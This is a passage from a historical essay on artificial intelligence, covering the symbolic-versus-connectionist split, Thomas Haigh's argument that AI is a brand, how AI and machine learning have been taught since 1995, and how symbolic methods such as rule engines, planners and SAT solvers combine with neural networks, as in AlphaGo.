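| Symbolic | 65,522 | expert system, knowledge representation, theorem prover, minimax, Lisp |
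| Connectionist | 106,278 | artificial neural network, perceptron, deep learning, Boltzmann machine |

For each period, they counted how many articles in each collection other researchers were citing, adjusted for the growth of the whole database, and divided the connectionist figure by the symbolic one. The ratio is above 1 in the 1940s and 1950s, falls below 1 in the 1960s and rises above it again in the mid-1990s.

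The result depends partly on the search terms. "Minimax" is a common word in statistics and a "lisp" is also a speech impediment, so some of the articles in the symbolic search probably have nothing to do with AI. The connectionist search leaves out the plain phrase "neural network", which many writers in the 1980s used without "artificial". The symbolic search leaves out "constraint satisfaction" and "ontology". Neither search includes support-vector machines, decision trees or Bayesian networks, although much machine-learning research between 1990 and 2010 was about them.

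Applied engineering causes a larger distortion. A civil engineer who predicts the strength of concrete with an artificial neural network will usually mention the network in the abstract, and so counts as a connectionist regardless of any views about the mind. A company that runs its business rules on the descendant of an expert system seldom publishes anything, and by the 1990s it no longer used the term "expert system". The ratio therefore measures how often researchers in all fields named each set of tools. It probably dates the change within AI too early, since AI textbooks of the time still gave networks only a chapter or two. Cardon and colleagues write that connectionism became dominant in the mid-1990s "under the banner of deep learning", but that name came into use about a decade later.

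They also mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 articles that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors cited by the same articles. A clustering algorithm found two groups. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell are in the symbolic cluster, and David Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton are in the connectionist one. The map is good evidence that two groups of researchers had separate reading lists. But the symbolic cluster also contains Hubert Dreyfus and Rodney Brooks, who spent years attacking symbolic AI, because articles that discuss it also cite its critics. The connectionist cluster contains Vladimir Vapnik, of the support-vector machine, and Leo Breiman, who worked on decision trees, so "machine learning" would be a better label for it.

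### Haigh's argument that AI is a brand

Deep learning researchers did not at first call their field AI. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and found few who were interested. Two years later Facebook hired LeCun to run a new laboratory, which it named Facebook AI Research. By 2016 the change was almost complete. For a master's dissertation, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) interviewed twelve researchers and noted that some writers had once treated neural networks as a competitor to AI, but that people now regarded them as a type of AI.

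Thomas Haigh explains this by calling artificial intelligence a brand, which he means as a description, not an insult. Companies keep a brand name while they replace the products under it. Similarly, the name AI covered only symbolic work from the 1970s to the 1990s and in the last decade came to mean mostly neural networks. Whether people called a piece of work AI depended more on who did it and who paid for it than on its technical content. In the 1970s, for example, ARPA classified speech recognition as AI and IBM did not.

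Haigh was puzzled that the computer industry gave new technology the old name "artificial intelligence", since it usually gives old ideas new names, as when "electronic data processing" gave way to "management information systems". In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he attributes this to popular culture. "Machine learning" sounds technical, but people know artificial intelligence from films and novels, which makes predictions of superhuman machines easier to believe and to sell.

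Haigh offers little direct evidence for this, such as testimony from the people who chose the name. His slides suggest another reason. The closest parallel he finds is "cashless society", a phrase that was popular in the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2010s. It names a future that has not arrived, so no failed product can make it obsolete. "Expert system" named a product, so the term fell out of favor when the product did.

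Other accounts put performance first. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that large amounts of data had displaced explicit modelling in speech, writing, text and social data, one after another. On this view, networks won because they made fewer mistakes, and the contest results support that explanation. Haigh accepts much of it, writing that the tools of the 2010s "exceeded expectations in one application after another", a claim he would not make about symbolic AI.

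The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Accuracy explains why vision researchers gave up their hand-designed features within a few years, but not why they began to call the replacement AI, since in 2012 they already had two adequate names for it.

The comparison with a brand seems weaker in one respect, because a field can replace its techniques and still keep its aim, as medicine did when it gave up bloodletting. McCarthy thought of AI as the study of how machines can achieve goals, by whatever method, and the 1955 proposal listed neuron nets among its topics. Some of the people who brought the name back shared that aim. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company DeepMind, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" for machines with the broad abilities of people. Such researchers saw the name as an accurate description of what they were trying to build, as well as good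 advertising. The thesis explains the years of exclusion better. McCarthy's aim did not require AI to leave out learning machines made of weights, but its textbooks left them out for about two decades.

### What people mean by AI in 2025 and 2026

At Haigh's university in 2025, anyone who mentioned artificial intelligence almost certainly meant generative AI, the systems that produce text and pictures. The everyday meaning of the term no longer included much of the work that had earned deep learning its reputation, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

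The linguist Emily Bender describes a much wider usage of the term. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) lists systems that predict protein shapes, play chess and Go, translate, transcribe, recommend products, match faces and generate text, and she concludes that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. That is true of the seventy years as a whole but less true of the present, since the recent systems she cites for proteins, Go, faces and text are all neural networks with many layers, trained by backpropagation. Announcing a talk for November 2025, Haigh similarly claimed that the technologies called AI have been only loosely connected to each other, which fits the years from 1955 to 2010 better than those since. He added that none had come close to human-like intelligence, a judgement that has dated quickly and that his thesis does not depend on.

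In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the psychologist Guest (2026) proposes defining AI as a relationship between people and artefacts in which the artefact appears to do human cognitive work. By this definition, an abacus and an alarm clock count as AI. The definition is useful for asking how a machine affects the people around it, but it does not distinguish a rule base from a neural network.

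Historians are also questioning the story of two rival camps. Steels, Dooms and van Trijp (2026), in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, describe the field as many connected lines of research that change, recombine and sometimes disappear. Their university in Brussels, VUB (2026), reports that they believe this variety is now at risk. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I.*, argues that the people who built the early neural networks deliberately made room for intuition and emotion. If so, researchers who treated networks as statistical models in the 1990s left out intuition and emotion as well as the comparison with nerve cells.

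Haigh's own book has taken longer to publish. It began as a journal essay, which the editor rejected, and then outgrew the MIT Press series of short introductions for which he had written it. He explains on his *AI History Project* page that the press had stopped wanting books with a strong point of view in that series. Each of the eight chapters pairs a period with one famous system, from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver to ChatGPT. In December 2025, the New Books in Science podcast episode *Thomas Haigh on the History of “AI” as a Brand* described the book as forthcoming, with the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. It does not seem to have appeared since.

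## How universities have taught AI, machine learning and data science since 1995

Within a few years of 2012, companies and newspapers were using "AI" to mean neural networks, but university courses changed more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, strongly influenced what general AI courses covered for most of the period since. According to its publisher, more than 600 universities in 60 countries adopted the first edition. By 2020 Russell and Norvig listed over 1,400 schools using the book.

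### The rational agent

Most earlier textbooks went from one technique or famous program to the next. Russell and Norvig wanted a single idea to connect the subject. In the preface to the second edition (2003), they define AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. An agent is, in effect, a function from everything it has perceived to its next action. A rational agent chooses the action with the best expected result on some performance measure, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge.

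Almost anything that responds to its surroundings can be an agent. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that even a thermostat is one, in the lowest of the book's four classes, the reflex agents. The two infection programs would also belong in that class. The highest class is utility-based agents, which weigh each possible result by its probability and its value.

Suppose the hospital counts the harm of giving antibiotics to a healthy patient as 1 and the harm of leaving an infected patient untreated as 9. If the chance of infection is *p*, the expected harms are

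treat: 1 − *p*

wait: 9*p*

Treating is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 10%. Chow had proposed the same kind of calculation for character readers in 1957, so an idea from pattern recognition was now central to the standard AI textbook.

The calculation works the same way whether *p* comes from a Bayesian network, a logistic regression or a neural network. Russell and Norvig could therefore treat symbolic and connectionist programs as different ways to build an agent, without deciding which was the right theory of mind. Haigh traces the idea of an agent to cybernetics, the field McCarthy had wanted to get away from, and its interest in how organisms interact with their environments.

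Russell and Norvig's emphasis changed between their 2003 and 2020 prefaces. In 2003 they listed production systems (programs made of IF-THEN rules) and neural networks among the ways to build an agent, and wrote that the need to learn favoured "explicit knowledge representation and reasoning". In 2020 they dropped production systems and the remark about explicit knowledge, and listed "deep learning systems" instead of neural networks.

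The 2020 edition also changed the definition of the agent's goal. Earlier editions assumed that the designer knows the right performance measure and gives it to the agent, but in the 2020 edition the agent may be uncertain about what people want. At *p* = 5%, the hospital program should wait if the harm of an untreated infection is 9 (expected harm 0.45, against 0.95 for treating), but it should treat if the harm is 90 (4.5 against 0.95). If the program is uncertain which figure the doctors would accept, it has a good reason to ask them.

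### Neural networks in four editions

| Edition | Chapters | Where the book covers neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 27 | Chapter 19, shared with learning in Bayesian networks |
| 2003 | 27 | One section of chapter 20, "Statistical Learning Methods" |
| 2010 | 27 | One section of chapter 18, about 10 pages |
| 2020, US | 28 | Chapters 21 and 24, about 64 pages |

Coverage of neural networks in Russell and Norvig's textbook shrank before it grew. By 2003 no chapter title mentioned them, and the two explained that they had tied together statistical, symbolic and neural learning and added support-vector machines. Machine learning conferences were refusing papers on neural networks at the time, but fashion may not be the whole explanation. Warren Sarle and others had argued that a network is a kind of non-linear regression, and if so, a chapter on statistical methods is the natural place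 for it.

The third edition came out two years before a neural network won the ImageNet contest. It has more than a thousand pages and gives slightly fewer of them to neural networks than to decision trees. A student who learned AI from it in 2011 would have had little warning that neural networks were about to succeed, and the same was true of most computer vision researchers.

Russell and Norvig brought in specialists for the fourth edition. Ian Goodfellow, co-author of the main textbook on deep learning, contributed to the chapter on that subject. Jacob Devlin and Ming-Wei Chang, who had helped create Google's language model BERT, worked on the chapter about deep learning for language. Russell and Norvig write in the preface that they now focus more on machine learning than on hand-crafted knowledge because more data, more computing power and new algorithms are available.

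Meanwhile, the book's part on symbolic methods, which covers logic, knowledge representation and planning, shrank from about 245 pages in 2010 to about 177 in 2020. Part of the drop came from Russell and Norvig moving the exercises online. But the part on learning lost its exercises too, and it still grew from about 167 pages to 172.

The Global Edition of the same book has 29 chapters. The extra one, "Knowledge in Learning", covers explanation-based learning and the learning of logical rules, which were central to machine learning when its journal started in 1986. The chapter was in the second and third editions, but the fourth American edition dropped it.

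The order of topics in Russell and Norvig's textbook has hardly changed between editions. Search comes near the beginning, then logic and planning, then probability, and learning starts at chapter 18 or 19. Russell and Norvig estimated in 2003 that each chapter needs about a week of lectures, so the whole book takes two semesters. A one-semester course that followed the book from chapter 1 would end before reaching learning. They recommended picking chapters to suit the course, but the order still made neural networks easy to leave out.

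Nils Nilsson ordered the material differently from Russell and Norvig in *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* (1998). He had left neural networks out of his 1980 textbook, but the third chapter of this one covers them, built from the same threshold units he had written about in 1965. He used them to show how a machine that simply reacts to its inputs can learn to react better. Search and logic come later, when the machine has to plan. Like Russell and Norvig's textbook and David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Nilsson's book is about agents, so that theme did not require Russell and Norvig's order.

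### The textbooks on learning

Machine learning had its own textbooks, and by the early 2000s these hardly overlapped with Russell and Norvig. Among them, Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997) is the closest to the AI of its time. About five of its 13 chapters cover symbolic learning, including decision trees and learning sets of rules. Chapter 4 covers neural networks, and another chapter covers hybrids such as Shavlik and Towell's KBANN. Mitchell introduces the subject with a program that learns to play checkers, as Samuel's did in the 1950s, and traces the field to disciplines including AI, statistics, control theory, philosophy and psychology.

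Christopher Bishop's *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) starts with statistical pattern recognition and has a chapter on estimating probabilities before it covers networks. His *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) has one chapter of 14 on networks, followed by two on kernel methods. In its preface Bishop writes that pattern recognition came from engineering and machine learning from computer science, but that they can be seen as two sides of one field. Newell had thought the same of pattern recognition and AI in 1983, but by the time Bishop wrote his popular textbook, machine learning had replaced AI in the pairing.

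*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001), by the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, has almost nothing about AI. They wrote it to explain new ideas about learning in a statistical framework. Chapter 11 presents neural networks next to an older statistical method that also adds up curves fitted to weighted sums of the inputs. They complain there about the hype around networks and call them "just nonlinear statistical models". A reader could learn a great deal about learning from data without finding out that anyone had proposed networks as a theory of thought.

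*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, brings the brain and AI back into the history of neural networks. It describes one tradition that came in three waves, each with its own name: cybernetics from the 1940s to the 1960s, connectionism in the 1980s and 1990s, and deep learning from 2006. It covers symbolic AI only briefly, as the approach that failed, and uses Cyc as the example. Cyc's inference engine found a contradiction in a story about a man called Fred shaving. Its facts implied that Fred had electrical parts while he held an electric razor, but also that people have none, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

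These histories are all selective, and each suits its author's subject. Goodfellow and his colleagues are right that the deep networks of the 2010s descend from the perceptron, but their three names for the field leave out the influence of 1990s statistics, which supplied the cross-entropy error and the habit of testing on unseen data. Russell and Norvig's introduction is the fullest account, with sections on expert systems, the return of neural networks, probability, big data and deep learning. It presents them as periods in the history of a single field, though for about twenty years the people who worked on some of them would not have said they belonged to it.

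### Two courses in one catalogue

In the autumn of 2011 Stanford offered three free online computing courses, on introductory databases, artificial intelligence and machine learning. Norvig and Sebastian Thrun taught the AI course, which 160,000 people signed up for, and Andrew Ng taught machine learning. Nobody seems to have found it strange that AI and machine learning were separate courses, because Stanford had long taught them separately, as CS221 and CS229.

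The table compares CS221 as Stanford taught it in the late 2010s with two versions of CS229: the 20 lectures by Ng that Stanford released in 2008, and the 2023 lecture notes by Ng and Tengyu Ma.

| Topic | AI (CS221), late 2010s | Machine learning (CS229), 2008 | Machine learning (CS229), 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and game playing | Yes | No | No |
| Constraint satisfaction | Yes | No | No |
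| Logic | Yes, near the end | No | No |
| Bayesian networks | Yes | No | No |
| Linear and logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions over time and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural networks | Yes, near the start | Part of one lecture | A chapter |
| Large pretrained models | No | No | Part of a chapter |

The machine learning course, CS229, was as slow to take up neural networks as the AI textbook was. In 2008 its main classifier was the support-vector machine. The table also shows that the AI course introduces learning, while the machine learning course covers neither search nor logic. Students who took only CS229 would therefore not learn about the symbolic tradition, much as students in 1980 who took only AI did not learn about perceptrons.

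General AI courses elsewhere varied. In 2008 David Galles told his class at the University of San Francisco that most of the course had been about symbolic AI, in which he included decision trees, and that neural networks were "a little different". A 2007 lecture at Texas A&M University went straight from decision trees to neural networks, which it introduced as one form of learning from data. The same teacher used nearly the same slides in 2016. A deep network had won the ImageNet contest in between, but the basic material was still correct.

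AI courses continued to differ, so two graduates with "Artificial Intelligence" on their transcripts may have studied rather different topics. In 2023 Michigan State University's description of its AI course, which used Russell and Norvig, listed knowledge representation, reasoning, search, constraint satisfaction and agents, but not learning. The goals of a general AI course at UMass Amherst include search algorithms, support-vector machines, perceptrons and backpropagation.

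Some university catalogues have begun to name the older material separately. The 2026–27 AI degree at Portland State University requires "Classical Artificial Intelligence" in the third year and "Machine Learning" in the fourth. The word "classical" is needed because "artificial intelligence" can now also mean machine learning. The AI emphasis at the University of Wisconsin–Whitewater also lists an introduction to AI before one to machine learning, and Drake University includes a course on symbolic logic in its AI concentration.

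Oregon State University's introductory course covers symbolic AI, machine learning and deep learning in that order, and presents the field's history mainly as a competition between symbolic and connectionist AI. According to its notes, symbolic researchers thought that reasoning must come first and learning could wait, and connectionists thought the reverse. This is a good summary of the disagreement. The notes are less reliable in dating the golden age of connectionism to "1995–present", because their own example of the change in the 1990s is statistical machine translation, which did not use neural networks. The course also teaches that chatbots "cannot perform rigorous reasoning", which was out of date when students read it in 2026.

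### How data science got its own degrees

Statisticians had a separate reason to be unhappy with how universities divided up learning, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Statisticians in the data modelling culture assume a model of what is in the box, such as logistic regression, and use the data to estimate its parameters. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outputs well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

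Breiman thought that this had led statisticians to mistake conclusions about their models for conclusions about nature. The hospital's logistic regression implies that a fever raises the odds of infection by the same factor whatever the other findings are. If fever matters only when the white-cell count is raised, this is false, though the model may still fit a small set of records well enough to pass the usual checks. He proposed judging a model as machine learning researchers did, by how accurately it predicts cases that were not used to fit it.

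One of Breiman's examples came from consulting for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra. Standard statistical classifiers were hard to apply because spectra vary in length. Breiman's group wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a spectrum and grew a decision tree from about 25,000 known compounds. The tree was about 95% accurate. Feigenbaum's Dendral had interpreted mass spectra using rules from chemists. Breiman's questions also relied on chemical knowledge, but the tree-growing algorithm used the data to choose which ones to ask and in what order.

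David Cox, a distinguished statistician of the data modelling culture, replied to Breiman that he would rather start from a scientific question than from the data, and that successful prediction is often not the aim. This is a fair objection for a scientist who wants to know whether a drug works, because a model that predicts well can rest on associations that no longer hold when somebody intervenes, as Pearl's sprinkler example shows. But Breiman was right about much of the work that computer scientists were already taking over, in which the customer wanted the prediction.

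David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, took up the argument in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). He began with the University of Michigan's 2015 announcement of a $100 million data science initiative, which included hiring 35 new faculty. Statisticians wondered how data science differed from what they had always done. Donoho traced the idea of data science to John Tukey, who had called in 1962 for a science of analysing data that would be broader than mathematical statistics. Donoho thought most new degrees were too narrow because they largely combined statistics with machine learning on bigger computers. His own version gave equal standing to preparing data, visualising them and studying how people analyse them.

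Donoho also credited the success of Breiman's smaller culture to what the linguist Mark Liberman called the common task framework. Competitors use a public data set to try to predict the same thing, and a referee scores them on data they have not seen. ImageNet worked this way, and the UCI repository was similar but had no referee. Speech researchers funded by DARPA had adopted the framework in the 1980s, when the agency needed to show that its money produced progress. Langley had blamed easy scoring for narrowing machine learning, while Donoho called the framework the field's "secret sauce", and both seem right.

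Universities created new departments as well as new degrees. Carnegie Mellon had a centre for automated learning by 1997 and turned it into a Machine Learning Department in 2006, with Mitchell as its first head. The university's statistics department later added "data science" to its name, and in 2018 the university started an undergraduate degree in AI. Students there could then study decision trees in several departments, under at least three names.

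### The guidelines of 2013 and 2023

The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society revised their model curricula again in 2001, 2008 and 2013. By 2013 the AI area was called "Intelligent Systems", and all ten of its hours were in the second tier of topics. None were in the first tier, which every student had to cover, whereas the 1991 curriculum had required nine hours.

CS2023 reversed this, and the area became "Artificial Intelligence" again. ACM's *Introduction to CS2023* (2024) records that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence joined as a partner for the first time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (2024), Eric Eaton and Susan Epstein explain that the name is the most common term for these topics inside and outside computer science, which fits Haigh's account of AI as a brand. The hours listed in the curriculum are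 minimums.

| Topic | 2013, second tier | 2023, every student | 2023, added for students who focus on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and social impact | – | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 18 |

The 16 hours are about 6% of the 270 that the guidelines require for all of computer science. Four of the 16 also count towards algorithms or mathematics, so a department that already teaches graph search and probability needs only 12 more.

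The committee's July 2022 draft, ACM's *AI Version Alpha*, set ten hours for all students and ten more for those who went further. Over the next year and a half, large language models came into wide use, and the committee added generative models. One reviewer, quoted in ACM's *AI Beta Revision Report* (2023), wanted more machine learning and "specifically deep learning" because they were dominating the field. The committee replied that it had expanded both and increased the hours.

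Eaton and Epstein write that the new curriculum emphasizes subsymbolic methods and learned representations more than symbolic ones. But search is still the largest topic, with 11 hours over both columns for 2023, compared with 10 for machine learning. Search gained time during the drafting, as the 2022 draft gave the more advanced students only three hours of it.

Logical reasoning and planning are now electives. The 2022 draft had a unit called "Basic Symbolic Knowledge Representation and Reasoning". In the final version (ACM, 2023), the unit is called "Fundamental Knowledge Representation and Reasoning", and its main required topics are kinds of representation, probability and Bayesian reasoning. Students will still meet logic in discrete mathematics, but they can complete all 34 hours without seeing a program draw a conclusion from rules.

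### Whether to teach search and logic first

Another reviewer of the 2023 guidelines wanted to remove search from AI altogether, because any computer science student learns these algorithms anyway. This is true of the simplest methods, and the guidelines share those hours with the algorithms course. Time is another consideration, since a student who takes one AI course in 2026 will use neural networks every day afterwards and may reasonably expect to learn how they work before the last few weeks. Historical order is a weak argument against teaching them earlier, since chemistry courses do not begin with old theories such as phlogiston.

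The case for teaching search is stronger because, as Eaton and Epstein point out, it helps students to think of training as a search problem. In backpropagation, each setting of the weights is a position, each small correction is a move, and the error measures the distance from the goal. At a local minimum, every small move increases the error, an idea already familiar to a student who has watched a program get stuck in a maze. Search also needs no mathematics beyond an introductory computing course, while Russell and Norvig recommended calculus for neural networks. This makes it practical to teach search early, especially at colleges where students arrive with little calculus.

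The reasons to keep logic are different, and they do not require teaching it first. Eaton and Epstein say that symbolic approaches have unique capabilities, are common in practice, and make programs easier to interpret. They also expect more systems to combine learned and symbolic representations. These are good reasons to teach logic to anyone who will build such systems, but they are weaker reasons to spend several weeks on logical inference before a student has trained a classifier. Stanford's late-2010s course began with learning, ended with logic, and covered both.

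Moving logic to the end of a course carries some risk, because teachers who run late drop the last topics. For most of the period since 1995, Russell and Norvig's textbook also covered neural networks near the end.

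## Where symbolic methods went and how they are joined to networks today

University courses now give less time to logic, but industry never stopped using symbolic methods. After the market for expert systems collapsed, companies went on selling rule-based programs without calling them AI, and researchers in planning and logical reasoning held their own conferences and contests. In the past ten years, engineers have also combined many of these methods with neural networks, and one such combination produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

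### Rules, plans and knowledge graphs

An inference engine that compares every rule with every fact whenever something changes becomes very slow with thousands of rules. XCON avoided this with the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy designed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. Rete stores partial matches. Once the hospital program has recorded that a patient has a fever, the rule "fever AND raised white-cell count" is half matched, and the engine only has to check the count when it arrives. Drools, a widely used open-source rule engine, still runs on a descendant of Rete.

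Banks use such engines to approve or refuse loans, and insurers use them to set premiums. The rules mostly come from a company's written policies or from the law, so nobody has to interview experts to get them. A bank that has to explain a refusal can also point to the rule that caused it.

Since 2002, the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac has sold banks both a business-rule engine and neural networks that detect credit-card fraud. Neuron Data developed the engine, Blaze Advisor, from an expert-system shell it had sold in the 1980s. HNC Software, which had made its money from the fraud-detection networks, bought the engine in 2001, and Fair Isaac took over HNC a year later.

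A planner finds a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Most planners describe actions in a form that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson devised for the robot Shakey in 1971. Each description lists the action's preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. Moving a patient from the ward to the X-ray room requires the patient to be on the ward, makes "the patient is in X-ray" true and makes "the patient is on the ward" false. The planner searches through possible sequences, and many planners estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. The patient then ends up in both places at once, but the easier problem can be solved quickly and its solution usually shows which sequences are worth pursuing.

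In May 1999 NASA let a program that included a planner control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for short periods. From 2004 another planner helped staff on the ground schedule the daily work of two Mars rovers. The enemy soldiers in the 2005 video game F.E.A.R. chose their moves with a simplified version of Shakey's method.

Knowledge graphs store facts as links between named things, such as "Toronto – located in – Canada". Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012, the year a neural network won the ImageNet contest. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), reprinted from Nature, reports that the graph holds more than 500 billion facts and that Cyc was one of its inspirations. The graph has grown so large partly because it records facts about particular people, places and things, and includes much less of the common sense that Cyc was meant to capture.

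An ontology defines the categories that such facts use. SNOMED CT, a medical ontology with more than 350,000 concepts, defines viral pneumonia as a pneumonia caused by a virus. A program can infer from this that viral pneumonia is a viral disease, so a search for patients with viral diseases includes those with viral pneumonia even if nobody recorded them as having a viral disease. The method suits subjects whose definitions have few exceptions. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Nature that rules such as "people love their children" have too many exceptions, and that trying to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

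### How a satisfiability solver learns from a dead end

A satisfiability solver takes a list of yes-or-no conditions and either finds a way to meet all of them or proves that none exists. Programmers can translate many problems into this form. In planning, for example, a solver can determine whether any sequence of ten actions reaches the goal.

The example below is an order for a computer, the sort of problem XCON handled. There are six possible features: a fast processor (P), a slim case (S), an internal power supply (I), an external power supply (X), a large fan (F) and a dust filter (D). The solver needs each condition written as a clause, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true.

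| | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not P, or not I, or F | A fast processor with an internal supply needs a large fan |
| 2 | not I, or D | An internal supply needs a dust filter |
| 3 | not F, or not D | The large fan and the dust filter do not fit together |
| 4 | I, or X | The computer needs one supply or the other |
| 5 | not S, or not X | The slim case has no socket for an external supply |

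The solver guesses a value, then looks for any clause in which all the alternatives but one have failed, because the remaining one must hold. Suppose it first guesses that the computer has a fast processor. No clause forces anything yet, so it also guesses that the case is slim.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P is true | Guess |
| 2 | S is true | Guess |
| 3 | X is false | Clause 5 |
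| 4 | I is true | Clause 4 |
| 5 | F is true | Clause 1 |
| 6 | D is true | Clause 2 |

Clause 3 now fails. A 1962 procedure by Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland would go back to the latest guess and try a computer without the slim case, but it would not record what went wrong.

Modern solvers first work out why the clause failed, a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Clause 3 failed because F and D are both true. D is true because of I, by clause 2, so F and I cannot go together. F is true because of P and I, by clause 1, so P and I cannot go together. The solver stops there, since I is now the only item on the list that it set after its latest guess, and it adds what it has learned as a new clause:

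6. not P, or not I

The new clause doesn't mention the slim case, because the conflict came from combining the processor with the internal supply, and the slim case only led the solver to that combination. The solver therefore jumps back to the point just after it guessed P, where clause 6 forces I to be false. Clause 4 then makes X true, and clause 5 makes S false. Leaving out both the fan and the filter satisfies every clause, so the customer can have a fast processor with an external supply in an ordinary case. If the solver had guessed the values of a hundred unrelated features between P and S, it would have dropped those guesses too. Clause 6 also stops it from trying P and I together anywhere else in the search.

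If a customer insists on both the fast processor and the slim case, P and S become fixed requirements. The same chain of steps then leads to a failed clause, and since the solver has no guess to take back, this proves that no such computer exists. For larger problems, the solver can print the clauses it learned, in order, as a proof. A much simpler program can then check that each clause follows from those before it, so nobody has to trust the solver.

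This is a kind of machine learning that produces readable rules. Rina Dechter's 1986 "deep learning" was an early version of the idea.

### Solver progress and use

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built clause learning into a solver called GRASP in 1996. In 2001 a group at Princeton made it much faster with a solver called Chaff. Solvers spend most of their time finding clauses with only one alternative left. Chaff watched only two alternatives in each clause, because a clause with two still open cannot force a variable's value. Solvers of the early 1990s struggled with a few hundred variables, and current ones often handle industrial formulas with millions.

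Faster computers account for only part of this. In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran solvers about twenty years old on new machines, and new solvers on machines about twenty years old. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Nobody can guarantee that a solver will finish quickly. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for one simple family of problems, any proof built from the kind of step that produced clause 6 must be enormously long. These problems ask whether *n* + 1 pigeons can fit into *n* holes with one to a hole. The answer is obviously no, but a plain clause-learning solver would not finish in any practical amount of time with a few dozen pigeons. Engineers trust solvers because they work on the formulas that come up in practice, and people trust backpropagation for roughly the same reason.

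Chip designers use solvers to check that a revised circuit still does the same thing as the original. The solver searches for an input on which the two outputs differ, and if none exists, the circuits are equivalent. Some package managers, the programs that install other software, use solvers to find versions that work together. Amazon's cloud business translates customers' access rules into formulas and uses a solver to check whether an outsider could read the data. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company was running a billion such queries a day. These queries need an extended type of solver that also handles numbers and text. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner wrote one of the best-known solvers of this type, Z3, at Microsoft, and de Moura later created the proof checker Lean.

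Solvers have also settled questions in mathematics. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². A program checked the proof, which took up 200 terabytes and is too long for a person to read.

### A network that guides a search

People have combined networks with symbolic programs since at least the early 1990s, when Shavlik and Towell's KBANN turned rules into a network. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts such hybrids by which part mainly solves the problem. In some, the network helps a reasoning program. In others, symbolic knowledge helps train the network, and in the rest, each part supplies input to the other.

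AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched ahead through possible moves, as Samuel's checkers program had done in the 1950s. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many for search alone. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used "policy networks" to select moves and "value networks" to evaluate positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network that gave both a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.

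The search examines positions one at a time, and at each step it follows the move with the highest score

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average estimate of the positions already examined after that move, and *P* is the network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of those visits in which the search chose this move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times.

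| Move | *Q* | *P* | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.450 |

The search tries B next. A still looks better on average, but the search has examined it so often that another look would add little. The network assigned C a very low probability, so the search has hardly examined it.

The search also helped train the network. After many such steps, AlphaGo Zero mostly played the move the search had visited most often, and the visit counts were usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training therefore adjusted the network's probabilities towards the visit counts and its estimates towards the results of the games. It minimised the sum of a squared error for the estimates, a cross-entropy for the moves and a weight decay term. The search has no usable gradient, but backpropagation did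 not have to pass through it because the search only supplied training targets.

The program had the rules of Go but no human games to learn from. It started from random play and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, DeepMind (2017) reported.

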